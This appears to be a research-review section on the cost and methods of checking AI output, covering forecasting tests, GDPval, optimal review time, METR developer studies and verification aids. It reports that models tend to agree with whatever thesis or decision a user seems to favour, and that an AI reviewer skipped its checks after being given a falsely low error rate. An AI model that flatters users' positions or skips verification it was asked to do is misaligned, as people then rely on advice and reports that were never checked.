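Some forecasters doubt that the AI systems do much independent thinking. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the models see the market's current price. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter, notes in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on market questions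 than they would have by copying the price. None of them, including the superforecasters, clearly beat the price.

This objection matters more to someone planning strategy than to someone who only wants a good forecast on a question that already has a market. There is usually no market on whether a particular company should open in Leeds. Copying can't fully explain the Metaculus results, since the bots there couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

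Most questions in these tests are also narrower than strategic ones. One from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Forecasters seem to do worse on the progress of AI itself. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof that September. A 5% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. One miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

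### Checking a model against itself

Someone can check a model's probabilities with little effort, and without knowing the outcome, by asking it several related questions and seeing whether the answers are consistent. The chance that a competitor opens a shop by June can't be higher than the chance that it opens one by December. The chance that the shop opens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%.

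Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a shop will open by June, and in a separate conversation gives a 40% chance that it won't. The two add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. Lowering both by five points, to 65% and 35%, improves the model's total Brier score whatever happens. If the shop opens, the total falls from 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 to 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245. If it doesn't, the total falls from 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85 to 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845.

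But the guaranteed improvement is only 0.005, and the corrected forecasts could still be far from the truth. If one model answered 90% and 10% and another answered 10% and 90%, both would pass the check. At least one must be badly wrong, but the check can't show which. A person can also give perfectly consistent answers that are all based on the same mistaken theory of the market.

The check works on advice too. A manager could ask in one conversation whether the company should open in Leeds, and in another whether it should stay out, giving the same facts each time. A model that recommends both has probably just agreed with whatever the manager seemed to favour. Trzoss and colleagues found that models also tended to support the thesis in the question when writing the exam essays. Consistent advice would rule out this fault, but the advice could still be bad.

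Simple consistency checks will probably catch fewer errors as models improve. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that AI systems understand that probabilities add up to 100%. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but has since changed position.

### Testing on past events

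Researchers can also avoid the wait by asking models to "forecast" events that have already happened. They can ask thousands of such questions in a day and score the answers immediately. The difficulty is keeping the outcomes from the model.

A model may have learned the outcome of a past event in training. If it can search the web, it may also find a page written after the event. Even a page about something else can reveal the answer, for example by calling someone "the former chief executive" when the question is whether that person will resign. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) reduces this risk by replaying past events in a controlled environment and withholding the outcomes and market prices. That can't remove what a model learned in training, so researchers also need events from after its training ended.

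A few leaks can change a close result. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an AI system with a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If the leaks were spread evenly, a system that read 50 results per question would have about a 56% chance of encountering at least one leak on each question. The leaks were probably concentrated in fewer questions, but knowing the answers to 2.7% of typical questions would have been enough to produce the whole lead if the system would otherwise have matched the superforecasters' score.

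According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the markets and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls on what the AI system could know. The AI system did about as well as the markets, and its explanation for one forecast showed that it had relied heavily on them. The Federal Reserve schedules eight meetings a year, so a test like this covers only about a dozen decisions by the spring of 2026.

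Testing on past events is least useful for long-term strategy. If a model's training ended in June 2026, researchers testing it that December have only six months of events that it can't have learned about. To test five-year forecasts whose outcomes weren't in the training data, they would have to wait until 2031 or use a model trained only on text from before 2022.

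## How much checking is worth its cost?

Anyone who uses AI output has to decide when to stop checking it. Few people can spend 42 hours checking a report with 40 references, and nobody can wait until 2031 to act on every five-year forecast. Stopping early lets errors through, but checking for too long can take more time than the errors would have wasted.

### GDPval's review arithmetic

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested AI models on work that professionals in 44 occupations do on a computer, such as preparing slide decks and spreadsheets. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The researchers also estimated how much time an expert would save by using a model.

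By the experts' own estimates, one of these tasks takes a person 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times as fast. But somebody has to review the result, and the graders took an average of 109 minutes to do so. Suppose an expert asks the model for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is:

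expected time = model time + review time + (1 − *w*) × human time

Here *w* is the share of drafts that are good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues set it to the share that graders preferred to the human expert's work, which was 39% for GPT-5:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, it takes 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 attempts on average, at 113.5 minutes each. The total is 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working alone. The cost saving shrinks similarly, from 474-fold to between 1.18-fold and 1.63-fold.

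Using a model saves time only if *w* is above about 113.5/404, or 28%. GPT-4o, an older model, reached 12.5%. It produced drafts 327 times as fast as an expert, but an expert who used it and reviewed its work would have taken longer than one who worked without it.

The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the table applies the one-draft formula to that figure and to some higher, illustrative ones. It assumes that every model is as fast as GPT-5.

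| Share of drafts good enough to use | Expected minutes per task | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12 times |
| 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 325 | 1.24 times |
| 70% | 235 | 1.72 times |
| 90% | 154 | 2.63 times |
| 100% | 113.5 | 3.56 times |

Even if every draft were good enough, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each one, so the gain can't exceed 404/113.5, or about 3.6 times. A model that answered instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts this limit with OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, which described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts".

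The same reasoning is known in computing as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to jobs of different sizes. If a person has to inspect a fixed share of the output, a job twice as long needs twice as much checking. A better model can reduce the checking time per page, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of pages. Liang derives this from assumptions, not measurements, and the argument fails where a program can do the checking, as with tests and formal proofs.

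GDPval's estimated speedup of 1.12 is probably too low for many jobs, because GDPval treats a draft as useless unless it beats an expert's work. Other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing drafts rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. An expert who redid only those would redo at most 0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 18% of tasks, and would work about 2.2 times as fast as without the model.

However, the formula assumes that the reviewer notices every bad draft, so it leaves out the harm done by those the reviewer misses. The experts rated about 3% of the losing drafts catastrophic, meaning they contained errors on the scale of a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

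### When to stop checking

GDPval treats review time as fixed, but a reviewer can spend ten minutes or three hours. Lijo works out how long to review with a model from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s.

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and that an error, if there is one, takes an average of κ (kappa) minutes to find. If the checker searches steadily with no idea where the error is, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

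1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86%, and 15 minutes finds 95%, so each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before.

An error that the checker finds takes *R* minutes to repair. An escaped error, one that gets past checking and into use, costs *c* minutes of somebody's time later on. Finding an error therefore saves *c* − *R* minutes. At the start of the search, the chance of finding one is *q*/κ per minute, so each minute of checking saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes later. Checking is worth starting only if that is more than one minute, which requires *q* to be above a threshold that Lijo calls *q*†:

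*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

As the search goes on, the saving per minute shrinks by the factor e^(−*V*/κ). The checker should stop when it has fallen to exactly one minute:

*q*(*c* − *R*)/κ × e^(−*V*/κ) = 1

Solving this for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†)

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%, contain an error. If 5% do, the best checking time is 5 × ln(5.9) ≈ 8.9 minutes per draft.

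Without checking, errors in these drafts would later take up an average of 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes per draft. With 8.9 minutes of checking per draft, the total falls to about 14.4 minutes, including the checking, the repairs and the time lost to errors that still escape. An hour of checking per draft would catch practically every error, but the total would be about 60.5 minutes, twice the total with no checking.

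If the error rate is below a threshold *q*† of 0.85%, the best choice is not to check. But the only way to learn that the rate is so low is to check a lot of drafts. As with random tests of a program, the evidence is a long run without failures. It takes 352 thorough audits without an error, or roughly 3/*q*†, to be 95% confident that the model is below the threshold.

This is a demanding test. A model with a 0.5% error rate doesn't need checking in this example, yet it has only a 17% chance of making no errors in 352 audits. The audits also cover only one kind of task, and a new version of the model would presumably need new audits.

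### Why a better model may not reduce escaped errors

The table shows the best checking time in Lijo's example for models with different error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 5 |

The model in the fourth row is 20 times as reliable as the one in the first, but just as many errors escape. The checker stops when the chance that an undetected error remains falls to 0.85%, because after that another minute of checking saves less than a minute. With a better model, the checker reaches that point sooner and spends the remaining time on something else. Fewer errors escape only when the model is so reliable that checking its output isn't worth the time at all.

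A tenfold fall in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking as long as the rate stays above the threshold. So when the stakes are high enough to justify checking even very reliable models, going from 99% accuracy to 99.9% saves as much time as going from 90% to 99%.

A checker has reason to let fewer errors through only if errors are quicker to find or do more harm when missed. If a missed error wasted 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%, and a draft with a 5% chance of an error would be worth checking for about 20 minutes.

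These results are theoretical and depend on some doubtful assumptions. The theory assumes that a draft contains at most one error, repairs never introduce new ones, and checkers never mistake a correct statement for an error. It also assumes that the checker knows the error rate and decides in advance how long to spend. Lijo shows that if the checker instead stops at the first error found, the share of drafts with an escaped error is no longer constant. It rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when the AI errs 30% of the time to 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time.

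The assumption that errors are always equally hard to find may matter more. A better model may make fewer but subtler mistakes. For example, curl's maintainers now take longer to assess long, mostly accurate bug reports than they took to assess the earlier nonsensical ones. If a new model halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but its errors take ten minutes to find instead of five, the threshold doubles to 1.7% and a sensible checker lets through twice as many errors as before.

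The formula also implies that some claims aren't worth checking even if they are almost certainly wrong. This happens when finding an error takes more time than the error would waste, which puts *q*† above 100%. A person would do better not to use such a claim, but Lijo's model leaves out that choice.

### The cost of over-trust

Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six minutes. A study that only timed them would put the second analyst ahead, but the 28-minute lead will disappear if the two errors left in the brief take more than 14 minutes each to sort out later.

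Over-trust means believing that a model errs less often than it does, and so checking too little. In Lijo's example, suppose the true error rate is 10% but the checker believes it is 1%. The checker spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3, and also has fewer errors to repair, which saves about 12 minutes in total. But ten times as many errors escape, and they cost an extra 46 minutes per draft. The net loss is about 33.5 minutes. In general, for a checker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still does some checking, the loss is:

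κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

The same formula applies when a checker trusts the model too little, with *m* below one. A checker who thinks the model errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven minutes per draft. Guessing too high is therefore safer when the error rate is uncertain.

A measured time saving can hide a loss, as an experiment with management consultants shows. The researchers chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those given GPT-4 and some guidance on using it averaged 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo divides the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in wrong answers to get about 47 minutes saved per additional wrong answer. GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if correcting a wrong answer took less time than that.

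The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged it correctly and not cared much about mistakes in an experiment. Lijo notes that the published data can't distinguish these explanations.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that each gave three figures for each of three companies, taken from financial reports published after the model's training. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking every figure took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of briefs had an error.

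When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more at higher rates, as the theory predicts. But in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, rather than adjusting gradually. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked everything in every review.

At intermediate error rates, a partial check would have been slightly better than a full check or none. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, so at an error rate of 5% the expected time lost would have been about 23 minutes, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for no check.

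To create over-trust, Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts had errors when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in escaped errors. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the harm came entirely from the lookups it skipped.

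A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

In one case in the test, checking was a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5 made no errors of its own in 140 drafts, which suggests an error rate below 2.1%, and a full check is worth its cost only at 4.5% or more. Sonnet reviewed 20 of Haiku's drafts and found nothing to correct, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs by itself.

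These measurements come from a small experiment with one reviewer whose instructions stated the costs, so they don't show how people check. They also can't confirm that escaped errors stay constant as models improve, because nine lookups caught every planted error.

### METR's developer study

People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them, according to the best-known experiment on the subject, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The experiment, conducted for METR, had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When allowed AI, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

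Before they started, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. People who misjudge AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points are unlikely to find the best amount of checking by instinct.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and more prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, which is too little to explain the slowdown by itself. Becker and colleagues also point to the size of the projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and to how well the developers already knew them.

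Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the headline figure depends on the method of averaging. The 19% is the typical proportional change per task, but AI raised the total number of hours by 24%. Under a more cautious statistical method, chosen because there were so few developers, the range of plausible values for the 19% just includes zero. And because developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

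The study also contains a rough measure of the errors developers missed, which is the time they spent on corrections after another person had reviewed the code. They spent an average of 14.9 minutes if they had used AI and 9.7 minutes if they hadn't, though the difference may be due to chance.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first study and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR believes the true gain is larger.

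METR's other evidence since then points to larger gains but is weaker. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long seven of its own staff would have needed to do their AI-assisted tasks by hand. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR treats these figures as an upper limit, partly because people use AI for minor jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In May 2026, METR reported a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) warns against taking such answers at face value, given how wrong the developers in the first study were.

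In July, METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in the amount of code contributors at Anthropic produce. Part of that rise comes from people spending more of their time on coding when AI makes it easier, so their speed rose less than eightfold.

None of these later figures counts escaped errors. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that do, from 22,000 developers whose work the company Faros AI tracks. By May 2026 the developers were still producing more than before, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. The data have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of this AI caused.

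### Who bears the cost of a skipped check?

Lijo's formula gives the best amount of checking for everyone together, but the person who decides whether to check may bear only part of the loss from an error. In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, if an escaped error takes up 60 minutes of the checker's time and other people lose the remaining 540, the checker's own threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, so checking isn't worthwhile for the checker. Without the check, the checker loses an average of three minutes per draft and everyone else loses 27. To an observer, skipping the check looks the same as over-trust, but teaching the checker the true error rate wouldn't change the decision.

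*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict between workers and employers. In its theory, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI model without checking the result, or give it to the model and check the result. The worker picks the option that is best for them, while the employer cares more about success and less about the worker's effort.

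In their main numerical example, a success is worth 8 points to the worker and a failure costs 6. For the employer the figures are 14 and 12, and the employer counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI model 65%. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs the worker 2 points of effort, and that the worker is too poor at spotting the model's errors for checking to be worthwhile. The expected scores are then:

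| | By hand | AI without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 |
| Employer | 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 | 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9 |

The worker hands the task to the AI model sensibly, without misjudging it or being careless, but the employer is worse off. A colleague who was better at checking might find 59% of the model's errors before further checking stopped being worth the effort. After redoing those tasks by hand, the colleague would succeed about 80% of the time, so the same model would worsen the first worker's results and improve the colleague's.

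Improving the model can even make results worse. Suppose a task takes only 1 point of effort by hand, and the worker can't check the model's output. If the model succeeds 65% of the time, the worker scores 3.5 by hand and 3.1 by delegating, so the worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the model improves to 70%, delegating scores 3.8, so the worker switches and the success rate falls to 70%. An employer could prevent this by giving workers a larger stake in success, or by rewarding checking if the employer can see how much of it workers do.

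Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi prove these patterns for their model but don't test whether workers behave this way. They show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched a panel of experts on every condition in 17 cases. With AI, the clinician matched the panel in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched it in 14. This resembles the theory's more pessimistic case, but the clinician's scores with and without AI differ by only two X-rays.

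Skipping a check can also cost people outside the firm money. Suppose an AI model does a task for $1 that would cost $100 by hand, and checking the result would cost $150. If errors in the unchecked work cost the firm an average of $20 and its customers $200, the firm saves $79 compared with doing the task by hand, but the firm and its customers together lose $121.

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy on cases like this. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing and knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result:

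cost of verifying = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

An experienced checker can judge a result without waiting as long for the outcome, but also earns more. If doubling the checker's experience halves the wait but triples the wage, checking costs 50% more. The formula includes the whole feedback delay in the cost, even if the expert does little work during it, because somebody remains responsible for any undetected error.

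One paper defines a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. It predicts that the gap will widen because computing keeps getting cheaper and human time doesn't. The prediction is based on assumed cost curves, and the paper doesn't measure the gap.

Catalini and colleagues' model also treats unverified AI work as adding nothing to useful output, which is too pessimistic. In Lijo's example, a firm whose AI model errs in 0.5% of drafts does best to use them unchecked. Catalini and colleagues are more convincing about firms that don't pay for their own errors. They recommend making such firms liable for the harm. In Lijo's terms, liability would bring a firm's *c* closer to the true cost of an error, so checking would become worthwhile at lower error rates.

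They also worry that a firm giving all its junior work to AI may save money now but later have nobody experienced enough to check the results, because people learn to spot errors partly by doing routine work themselves.

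## How can checking be made cheaper?

In Lijo's formula for the best checking time, fewer errors go undetected if each one takes less time to find. Most ways of saving that time require extra work earlier or leave some errors in place, so whether they are worth using depends on the job.

### Preparing the check in advance

A teacher who writes an answer key once can mark every pupil's test with it. Test suites for code and reference data for measurements work the same way. If the preparation takes *F* hours and cuts each later check from *v* hours to *u*, the time saved equals the preparation time after *F*/(*v* − *u*) checks. For example, a key that takes 100 hours to write and cuts each check from 60 minutes to 10 has saved 100 hours after 120 checks.

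*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how much time checking can take. When a company that bought a debt sues the debtor and gets no response, the court can rule for the company by default if its paperwork meets certain legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews up to 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year, at about four minutes each. For the study, lawyers and judges wrote guidelines for checking the requirements, and law students applied them to 188 cases to produce an answer key. Three students judged each case, and each took 14.1 minutes on average, so the answer key took about 133 hours, not counting the time spent on the guidelines.

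The key covers only those 188 cases, so researchers can reuse it to test people or AI tools but not to check new cases. The guidelines do apply to new cases, and they may help even without AI. Students who worked from a checklist caught 8 of 11 defects of the most serious kind. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects of this kind, and the court had rejected none of those six. But the students also had up to ten minutes per case.

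A mistake in a key affects every check that relies on it, as OpenAI found with its coding benchmarks.

In *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make checks of a model's judgement reusable too. A coding assistant, for example, may have an undocumented rule of thumb about when to sacrifice readability for speed. If the model wrote the rule down with its evidence and limits, an engineer could check it once, and later users could see who had approved it. However, a model's stated reasoning often differs from the process that produced its answer, so the model may not follow the approved rule.

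### Asking for a certificate

A model that has just used a source can often cite the part it used. If its output includes a 12% rise in sales, it can also include the two sales figures, such as 250 and 280, and their page numbers. The checker then looks up two numbers and does one division instead of searching the accounts.

Web searches made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of fact-checking in Huang and colleagues' comparison, so a checker who received all the necessary sources from the writer could save up to that much. But a writer can leave out sources that contradict the text, and a checker who suspects this still has to search.

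Worledge and colleagues built an AI tool that supplies quotations as certificates. A language model first picks out passages from the case file that bear on a requirement. Ordinary software then looks for each passage in the file and discards any it can't find. The model then uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation. The person reviewing the case only needs to check whether the quotations meet the requirement, because the software has already confirmed that they are in the file.

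In an experiment with 66 law students, those who had the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate at judging requirements and took 26% less time. This saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or 90 seconds for the seven requirements in a case. Errors fell by 62% on whether the evidence supported the size of the debt, which can require searching through many pages. The tool saved only 7% of the time on a requirement whose evidence was in a predictable place. The students corrected most of the tool's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation that they might have caught on their own.

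A quotation can show a reviewer that a file contains a signed statement, but the reviewer still has to look through the file to confirm that there isn't one.

### Which explanations help?

Models readily explain their answers, but most explanations don't give people enough to verify the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them do this. For example, a reader can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a passage in a trusted source. But a highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects isn't enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

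Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the AI's explanations let people verify its answers. In all five where they did, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit. The remaining three showed it, but people performed just as well when given only the AI's answer and confidence score. This supports the theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, though Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known.

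Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea in five maze experiments with 731 people. Participants had to identify which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

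In small and medium mazes, the path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest, 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer with the path, because following it took much less effort than solving the maze. A written path ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

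These results suggest that people over-rely on AI partly because they choose not to spend effort on checking, so making checks easier should reduce over-reliance. But the experimenters made sure that every wrong path contained a visible mistake, whereas a real model may give a convincing reason for a wrong answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 high-school graduates AI answers to science and mathematics problems so hard that the participants had little chance of checking them. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 58% of the wrong ones, and they accepted more of the right ones too. Those who saw arguments for and against accepted 46.9% of the wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers,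 so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. Even the most accurate groups misjudged about 40% of all the answers. Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful.

An explanation can also take the place of a check. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' (2026) *Show me the evidence*, 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI system's fact-checks. They could open two evidence documents without leaving the page, and 64% of them opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with about 56% of those given one. Although people given explanations read less evidence, the explanations had no clear effect on how often they accepted wrong fact-checks.

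### Splitting an answer into claims

A long report is easier to check when it is split into separate claims. Ten people can check four claims each, or a program can check dates while an expert judges medical claims. If a claim fails its check, the writer knows what to fix.

But the conclusion may be wrong even if every claim on the list is right. Suppose a report states that one town had 300 burglaries last year and another of the same size had 200, and concludes that the first town has a worse burglary problem. Both figures match police records, but the first town's police count attempted burglaries and the second town's don't. A person who checks only one of the figures has no reason to notice the difference.

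Comparing every claim in a report with every other would catch more errors, but 40 claims make 780 pairs, which would take 13 hours at a minute each. It is usually better to have the writer list the claims each conclusion depends on, including unstated ones such as "both police forces count burglaries the same way", and then to check those too. Even a complete list won't reveal what the report left out.

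People also tend to contribute less when a model splits up the task. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. In one version, a model divided each task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. On one set of questions it filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work. Of the questions the model got wrong, groups of three people answered 36.2% correctly without help and 21.8% with this help.

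### Spot checks

If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, a spot check of 20 claims will find at least one error about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Spot-checking estimates the error rate with little work, but it doesn't correct errors outside the sample. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and a person checks 20 at random. This takes 2% of the work of checking everything and finds one error on average. If the person corrects it, 49 errors remain among the 980 unchecked claims, which is still 5%.

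The estimate is also rough. Even if 14% of the claims were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, so a sample without errors can't rule out a rate that high. The estimate may still be good enough to choose between two models or decide whether to send a whole batch back.

Spot checks are a poor way to catch rare errors that do great harm. If one of the 1,000 claims recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, a sample of 20 has a 2% chance of including it. The person would have to check 950 claims for a 95% chance of finding it. Checking every dose and sampling the rest makes more sense.

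People may decide by themselves to check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that graded exams. Most began by regrading every exam, then decided that checking only some was more realistic. They gave priority to exams with no marks, full marks or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worst.

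A program that is cheap to run can also help choose which claims to check. Suppose it flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. In the batch of 1,000, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong claims and 95 of the 950 right ones. Checking 20 flagged claims then finds about six errors, compared with about one in 20 claims chosen at random. But someone who checks only flagged claims will never see the ten wrong claims the program missed, and the error rate among flagged claims is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole batch, so some random checks are still necessary.

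*Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) calculates how much this kind of screening can add when people can verify only a few items. The upper limit on the extra information rises with the square root of the number of items screened, so screening four times as many items doubles the limit. If the program's scores follow a bell curve, the actual gain grows much more slowly.

### Help from other models

Checking is quicker for a person who knows where to look. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and planted errors may differ from those researchers make.

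AI reviews are also fast. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that an AI system generated all its reviews for the AI conference AAAI-26 in less than 24 hours. In a survey that drew 5,834 responses, people generally found the AI reviews helpful and preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey recorded opinions, which are weaker evidence than a count of errors found.

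False alarms can cancel out the time saved by having a model review the work first. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 12 models reviewed code for computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Suppose a person has 100 designs, ten of them faulty, and reads everything the model rejects. Besides the faulty designs, the person would read about two correct ones at the lowest false-alarm rate and about 53 at the highest.

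People don't always filter out an AI checker's false alarms. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) tested an AI judge that looks for mistakes in AI-generated video advertisements. Reviewers accepted 75% of its complaints about how the product looked, but only 46% of those complaints held up in a separate review with the judge's output hidden. Earlier research on code was more encouraging. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI critics in a 2024 study caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some, and people working with a critic invented fewer than the critic did alone.

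*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from giving people only the hard cases. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had an AI system fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The system split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence and gave a verdict, and it repeated this process 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. The system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

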